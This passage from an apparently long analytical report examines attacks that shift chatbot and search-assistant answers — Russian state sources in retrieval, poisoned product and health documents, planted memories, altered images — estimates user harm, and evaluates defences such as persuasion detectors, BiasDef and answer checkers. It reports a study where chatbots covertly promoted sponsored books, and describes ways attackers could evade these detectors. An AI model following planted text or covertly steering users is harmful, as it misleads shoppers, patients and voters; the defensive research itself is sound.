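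The missing rise is good evidence against a last-minute surge but weaker evidence against a year-round campaign, because steady publishing would produce a steady rate. The 1% share matters more here because it applies however the campaign was timed, but it covers only citations. If a false story reached the chatbot through a blog that had copied it from a Pravda site, the count would miss the network's role.

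The data-void explanation fits the Latvian results badly too. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a chatbot had plenty of other pages to choose from. GDI asked only about data voids. Its results look like strong support for the explanation, but without matching questions on well-covered subjects, we can't tell how much the lack of coverage contributed to them.

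In its one test of cause and effect, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 websites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for 1 with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim rose from 10 to 13, though GDI notes that these numbers are too small to show a difference either way. The claims may have reached the model through other websites that repeated them.

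The language of the question explains the Latvian figures better than either theory. A search in Russian returns mostly Russian-language pages, and the Russian state publishes many of them, including on well-documented topics. The NATO centre's comparison with Sweden's 2026 election supports this. Russian-language answers there cited hostile-state sources 20.9% of the time, although Sweden has no Russian-speaking population as large as Latvia's. The higher figure in Latvia fits the centre's view that decades of Russian media aimed at Russian speakers abroad strengthened the effect.

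On this account, the Russian state influences chatbots' answers largely through news outlets it built for human readers. The report on Volnoye that Claude found came from Sputnik and the state news agency TASS, both of which would have published it even if chatbots didn't exist. Calling this grooming extends the term to all propaganda that a chatbot retrieves.

Grooming could still work on a smaller scale. Burke used one website and one article to get an invented deodorant into four answers, and a government could do the same with a rumour about one town or one vaccine batch. An audit of election questions would be unlikely to include that rumour.

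### How many people see these answers?

An audit measures how often chatbots give a certain kind of answer to the auditor's questions, not how many people receive such answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate this for the European Union. For each country c, the calculation is roughly

answers per month = P_c × n_c × u_c × r × 0.18.

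P_c is the population, and n_c is the share of people who use chatbots for news, taken from a Reuters survey. The group counts one visit a month for each of these people. u_c is the share of visits that concern Ukraine, which the group estimates from Google searches, and r is the average number of questions per visit to a chatbot on any subject. The 18% is the rate at which ISD found chatbots citing Russian state-attributed sources. Adding up the countries gives at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month, including 126,710 in Germany.

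The group calls this a conservative baseline, and some of its assumptions lower the total. People who rely on a chatbot for news probably use it more than once a month, and they can ask about the war without typing "Ukraine". But the 18% may raise the total, because ISD included questions worded in Russia's favour, and those produced Russian sources more often. Since the factors are multiplied, an error in any of them changes the total in proportion, so the method doesn't justify saying "at least".

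Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. If chatbots cited Russian sources as rarely as they cited hostile-state sources in Latvian-language answers about the election, the total would be about 112,000. At the rate for Russian-language answers, it would be about 970,000. Voters' questions about an election differ from questions about the war, so neither figure is a better estimate than 504,060, but the total depends heavily on which audit supplies the rate.

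The estimate also treats a citation as influence. It counts answers that quote Russia's defence ministry and note that its claim is unconfirmed, as well as answers that present the claim as fact. The American Sunlight Project introduces the total as a measure of exposure to "groomed outputs", but ISD's rate covers sources attributed to the Russian state, whether or not anyone aimed them at chatbots. If the Pravda network made up 1% of these citations, as in the Latvian study, and each answer had one such citation, about 5,000 answers a month across the European Union would cite the network.

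## What harm do shifted answers do to users?

The American Sunlight Project's estimate counts answers but doesn't measure their effects. A changed answer harms a shopper or a parent only if they see it, believe it and act on it, usually without noticing that anyone interfered. Researchers have measured these steps in separate studies with different people, so they haven't traced any one changed answer to a bad purchase or a missed vaccination.

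Many people could see such answers. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and 60% read Google's AI Overviews. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations. It is unknown how many of those answers an attacker had changed.

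### Do people notice the manipulation?

Lin and colleagues promoted brands by replacing words in shopping questions with synonyms, and they tested this method on 845 people in the United States. Participants imagined they were shopping with a chatbot that suggests questions. Each read one suggested question, in its original or altered wording, and then an answer to it from Llama 3 or Gemma.

Participants rated, among other things, how clear the question was, whether it favoured a brand and how satisfied they were with the answer. On 42 of 48 comparisons, the original and altered versions were statistically equivalent. Of the other six, three favoured the altered version, one favoured the original and two were inconclusive. With groups of about 70 people, the study could have missed small differences, but there was no sign that many participants noticed the manipulation.

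The study recorded which brand participants said they would pick after reading the answer. This is its closest measure of attitude change, because it included no question about whether participants' attitude to the brand had changed.

| Product | Picked the promoted brand, original question | Picked it, altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Internet provider | 23.9% | 39.1% |
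| Parcel delivery | 10.6% | 41.4% |
| Games console | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Investment platform | 14.1% | 40.3% |
| Laptop | 5.3% | 7.1% |

The differences for internet providers and laptops could be due to chance. The other differences are large, but they are close to a best case for the attacker, because Lin and colleagues chose the questions whose altered wording had affected the models most. Across all their questions, the average increase in mentions of a brand was only about two percentage points at most. The participants also spent no money and could consult only the chatbot's answer.

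Most people also miss far blunter steering. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. Some used a search page and others a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When they told the chatbot to promote those books, 22.3% of its users reported any bias. That fell to 14.6% when the researchers also told it to hide the promotion.

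When people noticed bias in the openly promotional version, about 80% of the books they named as promoted really were. Most people apparently didn't suspect anything. The chatbot's operator, not an outsider, gave the instructions, so the experiment shows how a steered model can affect shoppers, regardless of how it was steered.

### Do they believe the answer?

*Topic-FlipRAG* includes a small experiment on readers. Of 54 college students, half used a question-answering system with poisoned documents and half used the same system without them. Each student asked three rounds of questions on each of two topics, then gave an opinion on a seven-point scale, which the researchers rescaled from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

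The average on whether people should become vegetarian was 0.45 without poisoning and 0.61 with documents altered to favour vegetarianism. The average on whether humans should colonise space was 0.76 without poisoning and 0.59 with documents altered to oppose colonisation. Each difference is about one step on the seven-point scale.

With 27 people in each group, these estimates are very uncertain. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, a plausible value on this scale, the 95% interval for the first difference would be

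0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.3 × √(1/27 + 1/27) ≈ 0.16 ± 0.16,

or from about zero to 0.32. The paper describes no ratings from before the experiment, so the groups may also have differed from the start. Both differences went the way the attacker wanted, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the experiment can't show how long it lasted.

There is much better evidence that AI can change opinions when someone sets it up to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders across almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours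 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People who read an answer shaped by Ghostwriter, which supplies many invented statistics, may therefore be persuaded without noticing that the statistics are false.

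But this study tested deliberate persuasion rather than poisoned answers. A parent who asks one question about the HPV vaccine gets a few paragraphs, not 14 minutes of argument, though someone who went to the chatbot for advice may be less guarded than someone in a debate. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A lasting change of opinion would probably require repeated exposure, but people can make a purchase or a medical decision before the effect fades.

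Users are also more likely to believe a chatbot when they trust the source it cites. In a British survey for the Association of Online Publishers, 90% of people believed a chatbot's statement if they recognised its source as trustworthy, 25% if they had no strong view of it and 10% if they considered it untrustworthy, according to The Brussels Times' *Only 25% of AI users verify source from chatbots despite hallucinations*. This gives an attacker a reason to edit a Wikipedia page or copy the look of a known newspaper. In the same survey, 37% of people didn't realise AI can make errors.

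### Do they open the sources?

The best data on how often people open the sources an AI answer cites come from browsing records. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People opened a cited source on about 1% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to results pages without an Overview. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources and didn't study chatbots.

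People report much more checking than this. According to Press Gazette, 42% of those who use chatbots for news say that they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives 4%, which looks like a contradiction but has a different base, because it covers everyone surveyed. Only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and

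0.10 × 0.42 ≈ 4%.

In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), Reeves reports that 26% of ChatGPT users in the publishers' survey said they would click on at least one media link in a response. Publishers have an interest in showing that chatbots reduce their readership, so they have no reason to inflate that figure.

The surveys count people and the browsing study counts visits, so both can be right. Someone who considers themselves a regular checker may still open no sources on most days. People also tend to overstate their good habits when they report them, and 1% is so low that I would not rely on source checking to catch many poisoned answers. Checking helps even less when the attacker wrote the cited page.

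### Do they act on it?

Surveys suggest that many people have acted on a chatbot's advice at least once. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of AI users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. The same share said they had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot's recommendation.

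These figures reveal little about any single recommendation. If a person has m shopping conversations and each leads to a purchase with probability q, the chance of at least one purchase is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

This comes to 57.5% if people have 5 such conversations and q is about 16%, or if they have 50 and q is about 1.7%. Chat records don't settle the matter. Tannenbaum examined 67 real conversations about purchases, and no user reported buying anything or giving up on the idea. Only 18 conversations contained a later message from the user about the same purchase.

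Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, matched people's chatbot conversations with their browsing. When ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, 7.2% searched for the brand over the next week, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier periods. Visits to a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Brands in the same category that the answer hadn't named gained much less.

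The researchers didn't observe purchases, and they didn't assign the recommendations at random, so the users may already have had the recommended brand in mind. The researchers also work for Scrunch AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, and they don't disclose how many people they tracked.

The e-book experiment did assign people at random. By chance alone, they would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

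| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, told to hide the promotion | 40.7% |

When the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, people chose them somewhat more often than chance, but not significantly more often than people who used the search page did. The increase was far larger when the chatbot argued for the books. An attack that only moves a camera up a list may therefore sell few extra cameras, while one that gets the model to argue for the camera could sell many. The participants had agreed not to look up the books elsewhere, so 61.2% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary shopping.

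A chatbot can change a user's choice without making it worse. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. But the chatbot had picked from the books that best matched each request, so even the sponsored ones were reasonable choices. The test can't show what happens when the promoted product is bad or doesn't exist.

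### Who is harmed, and how strong is the evidence?

In the table, "documented" means that someone observed it in a product the public uses, including in demonstrations there.

| Who | Documented | Shown in an experiment | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who fall for fraud | ChatGPT linked to cloned shops that stole payment details | Copilot recommended cameras that don't exist | How much money buyers lost by following a chatbot's link |
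| Buyers who overpay | No measured case | Most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price | That buyers accept such offers without comparing prices |
| Patients | ChatGPT repeated an invented eye condition | Models called a dangerous acne drug safe in pregnancy after someone altered its photograph | That a patient took the wrong drug or refused a vaccine as a result |
| Honest sellers | Companies planted notes in chatbots' memories to favour themselves | Shoppers chose rival books half as often when a chatbot promoted the sponsored ones | How many sales real companies have lost |
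| Voters | Chatbots cited Russian state media in answers about an election | Poisoned documents and deliberate persuasion shifted opinions on policy | That a poisoned answer changed anyone's vote |

Most of the documented cases show bad answers rather than resulting harm to users. The cloned shops come closest to showing such harm because they stole from buyers, but the reports don't establish how many of those buyers found the shops through ChatGPT.

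The evidence on overpaying comes from an earlier study, described in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), in which the operator's instructions gently nudged the models towards the expensive flight and no real travellers took part. Patients can get bad answers even without an attacker. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit in which AI Overviews appeared in 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

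Sellers can lose sales even when buyers are content, and an honest camera maker could lose customers this way without ever learning why. When participants used the search page, 77.6% chose a book that wasn't sponsored, compared with 38.8% when they used the promotional chatbot. The models caused this drop partly by disparaging unsponsored books, attaching caveats or warnings to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. Conversations with more of this hedging were more likely to end in a sponsored choice.

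### An invented estimate

To estimate the total harm, multiply the number of people by the rate at each step:

expected loss = N × P(seen) × P(believed | seen) × P(acted | believed) × L.

N is the number of people who ask, and L is the average loss compared with what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a million people ask chatbots about cameras in a year, 2% see an answer that an attacker has changed, 30% of those believe it, 20% of the believers buy the camera, and each loses $100. All these figures are invented. The loss is

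1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.20 × $100 = $120,000.

The $120,000 loss averages 12 cents per person who asked, but it falls entirely on 1,200 buyers. The total would be $6,000 if attackers reached 0.1% of people instead of 2%, and $600,000 if they reached 10%. Nobody has measured this rate for cameras, so an estimate would have to cover that whole range.

The later steps are almost as uncertain. In the example, 6% of the people who see the changed answer buy the camera. At 1%, the rise in retailer visits that Iannelli and Ai found, the loss would be $20,000. At 38.8%, the gap between the promotional chatbot and the search page in the e-book experiment, it would be $776,000. Even 1% could be too high, because most visits to a retailer don't end in a purchase.

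### Is this worse than advertising?

There is a good case that the harm is small. People can check expensive purchases, and few people start their research with a chatbot. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports a YouGov survey in which 62% of people who search online started their product research with a search engine and 4% with AI. Only 17% of those who search with AI said they typically stop once they have its answer. Shoppers have also faced advertisements, fake reviews and search spam for decades, so a manipulated chatbot may only replace another bad influence.

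A chatbot gives one confident answer, written for the person who asked, with no visible sign that a seller influenced it. A search page shows competing results, and shoppers can learn to skip the advertisements. In the e-book experiment, paid placements on the search page barely changed what people chose, while the chatbot's arguments nearly tripled the rate at which they chose the promoted books. Labelling the promotion made no significant difference, and an outside attacker wouldn't add a label anyway.

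Users who check a recommendation can also miss the problem. Some of the people Iannelli and Ai tracked searched for the recommended brand by name. Such a search can confirm that a camera exists and find its maker's website, but it won't show the better camera that the chatbot left out.

The argument that shifted answers do little harm is fairly convincing for a $1,500 camera, because most buyers will research it before they pay. It is weaker for a $12 deodorant, which isn't worth the effort of checking. It is also weaker for a cloned shopping site, because a shopper may research the product carefully and never question the website. The argument is also weak for narrow medical questions, because a parent who looks for a second opinion on a rumour about one vaccine batch may find only the pages that misled the chatbot.

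## Which defences work?

People usually can't tell when an adversarial input has changed the answer they get, so the companies that run chatbots and search engines have to do most of the prevention. They can filter text before the model reads it, choose sources more carefully, train the model to resist manipulation, or check its answer before the user sees it. Gibberish and crude instructions are fairly easy to stop with one of these defences, but most of them fail against writing that is accurate and one-sided.

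### Filtering text before the model reads it

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds hard to predict. It has to score small pieces separately, because a short string hardly changes the average. Suppose a product description of 1,000 tokens contains a 30-token string found by calculation, and that the string has a perplexity of 10,000 and the rest a perplexity of 30 (both figures are invented). The perplexity of the whole description is

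exp( (30 ln 10,000 + 970 ln 30) / 1,000 ) ≈ 36,

which looks ordinary. A filter that scores ten tokens at a time would find the 10,000.

The filter fails on fluent text because it measures only how predictable the words are, not whether they are true or why someone wrote them. Sales copy written by a language model is predictable to a language model. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on 1,152 texts made with CORE, the method in which a model keeps revising its sales copy until the target ranks first. Half the texts imitate a shopper's reasoning and half imitate a customer's review.

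| Filter | Reasoning texts caught | Review texts caught | Honest texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, ten tokens at a time | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Safety classifier | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| List of suspicious phrases | 88.9% | 34.4% | 19.6% |
| Length over 3,437 characters | 87.2% | 80.2% | 1.1% |
| Persuasion detector | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.2% |

The safety classifier detects harmful content, and praise for a valve hose contains none. The perplexity filter did better on strings from StealthRank, the attack that rewards fluency, but still caught only 22% of them with a threshold the researchers had set on other product pages. With a threshold set on the StealthRank data, it would have caught 23% to 63%, depending on which model the strings came from, so an operator would need to adjust the filter for each kind of page.

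The persuasion detector in the last row is the researchers' own. An LLM judge scores each text from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. If sⱼ is the score for device j, wⱼ its weight and m the highest of the five scores, the total is

S = max( Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ, b(m) ), where b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise.

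The system flags a text when S reaches 0.55 and moves the product to the bottom of the ranking. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, and b is 0.53 when m is 0.7 and 0.59 when m is 0.8, so in practice one device scored at 0.8 is enough for a flag. The platform can therefore tell a seller which device caused the flag.

This defence blocked 449 of the 467 texts that had lifted their target into the top three. It does much worse on text that doesn't argue, flagging only 2.7% of descriptions with added statistics and 0.8% of those claiming that the product suits every user and setting, although such claims improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches. It caught 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews promoting informational web pages, compared with 98% and 100% of those promoting Amazon products. A campaigner's article about a vaccine is more like the web pages, so the defence may miss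 more of those too.

Yu and colleagues leave for future work a full test against an attacker who knows about the five devices. They did shorten the CORE texts until the listings were no longer than honest ones. The shortened texts reached the top three 17.5% to 19% of the time, compared with 51% at full length, and the detector stopped few of the ones that reached it. A length limit would therefore make the attack much less effective, even when no filter recognises it.

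But blunt limits also hurt honest sellers. In a smaller test, cutting every description to 500 characters blocked 104 of 105 otherwise successful attacks, and the persuasion detector blocked the same number. The cuts displaced 4.5% of the honest products that had been in the top three, while the detector displaced 0.6%. Having a model paraphrase every description blocked 98 of the attacks and displaced 4.0% of those products. Paraphrasing also undid 30 of 44 cases in which a seller had reached the top three with a harmless change of style, such as simpler wording.

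The detector needs one extra model call per product. At a false-positive rate of 1.2%, a shop with a million honest listings would demote 12,000 of them. There are two reasons to expect somewhat worse results elsewhere. First, GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, and a model may more easily recognise text written by its own family. Second, one author is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system.

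### Choosing what to retrieve

The true, one-sided passages of Wu and Saxena contain no instruction for a filter to find and no falsehood for a fact-checker to correct. Their defence, BiasDef, looks at the retrieved passages as a group instead. An attacker needs passages that match the question unusually well and also lean one way, and BiasDef searches for that combination:

1. It fetches 20 candidates to fill five places.
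2. It gives each candidate two numbers, its similarity to the question and its polarization score (its position on a line between the two sides of the debate).
3. It tries many cut-off points t for similarity. For each one, it compares the spread of polarization scores below the cut-off, q_L, with the spread above it, q_R, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q_L(y) log( q_L(y) / q_R(y) ). This is zero when the two spreads are identical and grows as they differ.
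4. It picks the cut-off with the largest divergence, discards every passage above it, and returns the five most similar passages that remain.

On the main collection of 452 questions, BiasDef reduced the shift in answers by a factor of 5.1 on Llama-3, 6.3 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and 8.6 on GPT-4.1. The factors were 2.5 and 4.9 on two other collections. Across these tests, about 12% to 40% of the shift remained.

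BiasDef removed every planted passage for more than 70% of the questions. When the attacker planted five or ten passages, they still took up about one of the five places on average. Older methods that favour varied passages let through a similar share of planted passages but lost 42% to 65% of the relevant genuine pages, compared with 6% to 25% for BiasDef. BiasDef adds about half a second per question.

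Wu and Saxena prove that, with unlimited data, the rule makes no mistakes if every planted passage matches the question better than every genuine one. With n candidate passages, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5). Halving the bound takes 2^(5/2) ≈ 5.7 times as many passages, so a system with only 20 would need about 113.

BiasDef can also wrongly flag genuine agreement as an attack. Suppose a parent asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe. The eight passages closest to the question summarise clinical trials that found it safe, and the other twelve are general pages about arguments over vaccination, with mixed views. Stance differs most between the eight and the twelve, so the rule would discard the trial summaries. If all twenty passages agreed that the vaccine was safe, their stances would differ little at any cut-off. The rule would still discard some of the closest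 passages, but the rest would support the same answer.

A one-sided majority does the most damage when its sources are the most relevant ones, as they often should be where experts have settled a question. Wu and Saxena's attack tests don't show how often this happens, because the researchers planted passages on one side of open-ended questions and measured how well the defence reversed the resulting shift in answers.

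Wu and Saxena argue that adaptive attackers who make their planted passages less extreme to avoid detection also weaken the attack. That seems right if they change only those passages. But they could also post slanted passages that match the question less well, so that the stances below the cut-off look like those above it. This would take more posts, and we can't tell from BiasDef's results whether it would work.

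Operators can also judge sources instead of passages, using ratings to give some websites more weight or lists to exclude others. GDI proposes an exclusion list of sites attributed to hostile states, updated as new ones appear, and calls it a partial solution. GDI's own test showed no sign that such a list makes a chatbot agree with fewer false claims, but the test was too small to be conclusive. A list doesn't block claims that unlisted websites have copied, and it doesn't cover new sites until someone adds them.

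Someone also has to decide which websites go on a list. Investigators can often use evidence to establish whether a hostile state runs a website, but judging whether a website is unreliable is much harder. Whoever makes that judgement for a popular chatbot gains influence over what millions of people read. A government could use such a list against critics, or a company could use it against competitors. Publishing the list, the reason for each entry and a way to appeal would make abuse easier to detect, but it would also tell attackers which sites to abandon.

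Excluding a source can remove information that the user needs. GDI doesn't object to a chatbot quoting a state outlet as long as it names the outlet and puts the claim in context. A reader who asks about the fighting in Ukraine may find it useful to know what Russia's defence ministry claims and that nobody has confirmed it. Exclusion lists suit cloned shops better, because no shopper benefits from a link to one.

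### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers want their models to obey the operator and the user but not a web page. They can train for this with pairs of conversations that are identical except that, in one of them, a retrieved page contains an instruction. Let y be a good answer to the clean version. Training then lowers

−log p(y | context with the planted instruction),

so the model learns to answer as if the instruction weren't there.

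Training probably explains some of the resistance to crude attacks on memory that Pulipaka and colleagues found in 2026. Optimised messages still usually worked, so training makes these attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

The method doesn't extend to passages that contain no instruction. If a page states that trials of a vaccine followed participants for only a few years, there is no instruction to delete from the clean version. A developer could delete the whole passage, but a model trained that way would learn to ignore what it retrieves, so retrieval would serve no purpose.

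The ranking can even help an attacker who gets text into a trusted part of the context, such as the system prompt of a custom health assistant or the user's message.

Warnings to the model add little protection. Yang and colleagues tried two against Ghostwriter, their attack that uses invented evidence. A warning placed before the user's question didn't work. A system prompt that told the model to watch for planted viewpoints and rely on its training helped slightly, but still failed when the claim was well disguised.

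### Removing the framing

Biased wording is a problem even when a page contains no instructions or false claims. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* found that standard defences against prompt injection and adversarial attacks were largely ineffective on FramingBench, its benchmark of reworded comparison articles. We would expect this because an article that calls one camera the obvious choice for travellers resembles ordinary articles written for human readers.

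The benchmark paper proposes two alternatives and reports that they were more effective: cleaning the documents first, and having users state their own criteria. A cleaned article about cameras might keep the details of the sensor, battery life and price but drop "the clear winner". It might also drop an honest reviewer's remark that the shutter button feels flimsy, which is information shoppers could use.

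Users can also defend themselves by stating their own criteria, which takes only a little thought. A shopper could ask for the camera under $500 with the longest battery life instead of asking for the best camera. Preliminary tests by Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that this helps, because sales language had less effect when a price limit was stated. The defence works only if the specifications are true and users know what they want.

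Research on probabilities also suggests that changing the text works better than warning the model. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares two remedies for models whose advice on high-stakes decisions depends on whether a text gives the chance of a good outcome or of a bad one. The first uses software to rewrite the text so that it gives both chances. For example, a leaflet would say that 1 person in 10,000 had a serious reaction and 9,999 did not. The second uses a prompt that tells the model to work out both chances itself and base its advice on them.

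The tests used 32 scenarios, four probability levels and three models, with 2,304 answers per condition. Both remedies made the advice less sensitive to framing, and rewriting the text helped more. But rewriting helps only when the framing is a number with a known complement that can be added, so it cannot help with a vivid story about one sick teenager. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes prompting, step-by-step reasoning and direct adjustment of a model's internal activity as defences that are only partial or work only in particular settings.

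### Checking the answer

An operator can also have a second model check the first model's answer. Yang and colleagues used gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly released OpenAI reasoning model that classifies text by whether it breaks a written policy. They wrote a policy for the kind of answer that Ghostwriter produces, then tested it on their own collection of misleading claims and on two existing datasets, BBQ (social bias) and ToxiGen (toxic statements about minorities).

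| Collection | Answers under attack flagged | Ordinary answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' own claims | 80.5% | 1.4% |
| BBQ | 76.8% | 2.1% |
| ToxiGen | 72.3% | 3.5% |

Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and GPT-4o with a detection prompt each caught at most 55% of the answers under attack. The tailored check takes about 0.45 seconds and costs about $0.001 per answer.

A false-positive rate of 1.4% sounds low, but attacks are probably rare. If one answer in 1,000 comes from an attack, the share of flagged answers that really do is

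(0.001 × 0.805) / (0.001 × 0.805 + 0.999 × 0.014) ≈ 5%.

The other 95% would be false alarms. The rate might be lower in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues measured it on answers to provocative questions. Few people asking about a camera would get an answer that resembles a stereotype or a medical myth. Even so, an operator would do better to add a caution or run a second check than to block every flagged answer.

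Yang and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who knows the policy. The paper prints the policy and anyone can download the model that applies it, so an attacker could keep trying new text until the answer isn't flagged. One version of Ghostwriter already rewrites each claim until a judge approves it, and a detector could replace the judge. The 80.5% is therefore the rate against attackers who don't adapt.

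The check also has trouble with slanted answers that contain nothing false. If a chatbot tells a parent that the HPV vaccine is generally safe but that some experts have concerns, the answer may contain no invented survey or extreme claim to flag. To identify what evidence was left out, a checker would need information beyond the answer itself.

An altered photograph causes a similar problem. If a model mistakes a dangerous acne drug for a prenatal supplement and calls it safe, the answer looks fine to a checker that doesn't see the picture, and one that does may make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues consider robust vision a largely unsolved problem. They also note that an attacker can try many altered images in private and post only one that works, so the success rates they report understate the risk. Until models' vision is more robust, a shopping or health assistant is safer if it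 relies on a barcode or a typed product name.

### What users, search engines and the law can do

Chatbots can link to their sources, though few people open the links. The links help journalists and researchers more than shoppers, because one person who traces a false claim to its source can warn others.

Users can do more to protect an assistant's memory. Search Engine Journal advises people to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any vendor opinion or trusted source they don't remember adding. It also suggests copying a page's text into the assistant instead of clicking a "Summarize with AI" button. This avoids the button's hidden request, but copying can pick up white text on a white background, which the assistant then receives as part of the user's own message.

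A suspicious user can also ask a chatbot to repeat its instructions. Yang and colleagues tried this against Ghostwriter and scored the recovered text from 0 (a perfect copy of the planted text) to 1 (nothing in common with it). GPT-4o refused, with scores of 0.90 or higher. DeepSeek-V3 revealed the most, scoring 0.418, but only in reply to an optimised question that no ordinary user would think of. Users can't infer from a refusal whether the instructions have been tampered with, because a chatbot with honest instructions may also keep them private.

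Search engines can punish websites that try to manipulate AI answers. Google's spam policy has listed "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as a form of spam since May 15, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), which describes the change as a clarification of existing rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get into AI answers.

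The threat of losing Google traffic could strongly deter a real camera maker, because most product research still starts with a search engine, but it is a much weaker deterrent to someone who can quickly set up another cheap website. The policy also covers only Google Search, so it doesn't address a planted memory in ChatGPT or a slanted assistant on Poe.

Manipulation is also hard to define. Search Engine Journal describes how a marketing agency, Nectiv, published a page of information for AI systems and linked to it from its website's footer. The page mentioned the size of the companies Nectiv works with, a detail that appeared nowhere else on the site. Within 48 hours, ChatGPT was citing the page and repeating its description of the agency. Anyone could see the page, and it may have been entirely accurate. A rule that banned it would also ban much ordinary marketing, but a looser rule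 would allow pages that omit everything unflattering.

Consumer law covers some of the same conduct. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule bans fake reviews and testimonials. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans fake reviews and paid promotion disguised as editorial content. A review from an invented customer still counts as fake if the seller wrote it for a chatbot, as long as shoppers can also read it.

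Hidden text is a harder case because shoppers don't read it. A regulator would probably have to argue that the seller misled shoppers through the chatbot's answer, and would need records of that answer to prove it. Consumer law generally covers businesses that sell things, so it is of little use against a political campaigner who posts one-sided articles about a vaccine.

### What does scepticism cost?

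A model that doubts everything it retrieves would resist planted text but would also ignore a recall notice. Suppose a share r of the texts or answers that a defence checks come from an attack. The defence stops a share h of these and wrongly stops a share f of the honest ones. If a missed attack costs L₁ and a wrongly stopped honest text costs L₂, the defence does more good than harm when

r·h·L₁ > (1 − r)·f·L₂.

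For gpt-oss-safeguard (h = 0.805 and f = 0.014), the check is worth running when r exceeds about 1.7%, if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful, r only has to exceed about 0.17%. An operator could therefore reasonably run the check on questions about medicines but not on questions about deodorant.

*ClashEval* suggests that a model can resist falsehoods better without rejecting more truths. But the study compares different models from 2024, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model more sceptical.

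When there was no attack, BiasDef lowered the score for retrieving relevant genuine pages from 0.64 to 0.56, or by about one-eighth. Wu and Saxena consider some loss unavoidable for any defence of this kind.

A defence's loss can be much larger than its average on the questions where new information matters most. On the day a maker recalls a camera because its battery overheats, a few notices closely match the question "is this camera safe?" and contradict years of favourable reviews. BiasDef looks for this pattern, so it might discard the notices. A persuasion detector would probably let them through, since recall notices don't use the persuasive language of advertisements. A source rating would help if the notices came from a regulator, but it would count against posts by the owners who first reported the fault on a small forum.

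Researchers could test whether a defence blocks false documents without also blocking true ones by trying it on two sets of new documents that contradict what the model would otherwise say. The false set could contain invented safety scares, and the true set could contain real recall notices from the weeks after the model's training ended. A defence that blocked 80% of the scares and 5% of the recalls would be useful, but one that blocked 80% of both would only make the model ignore new information.
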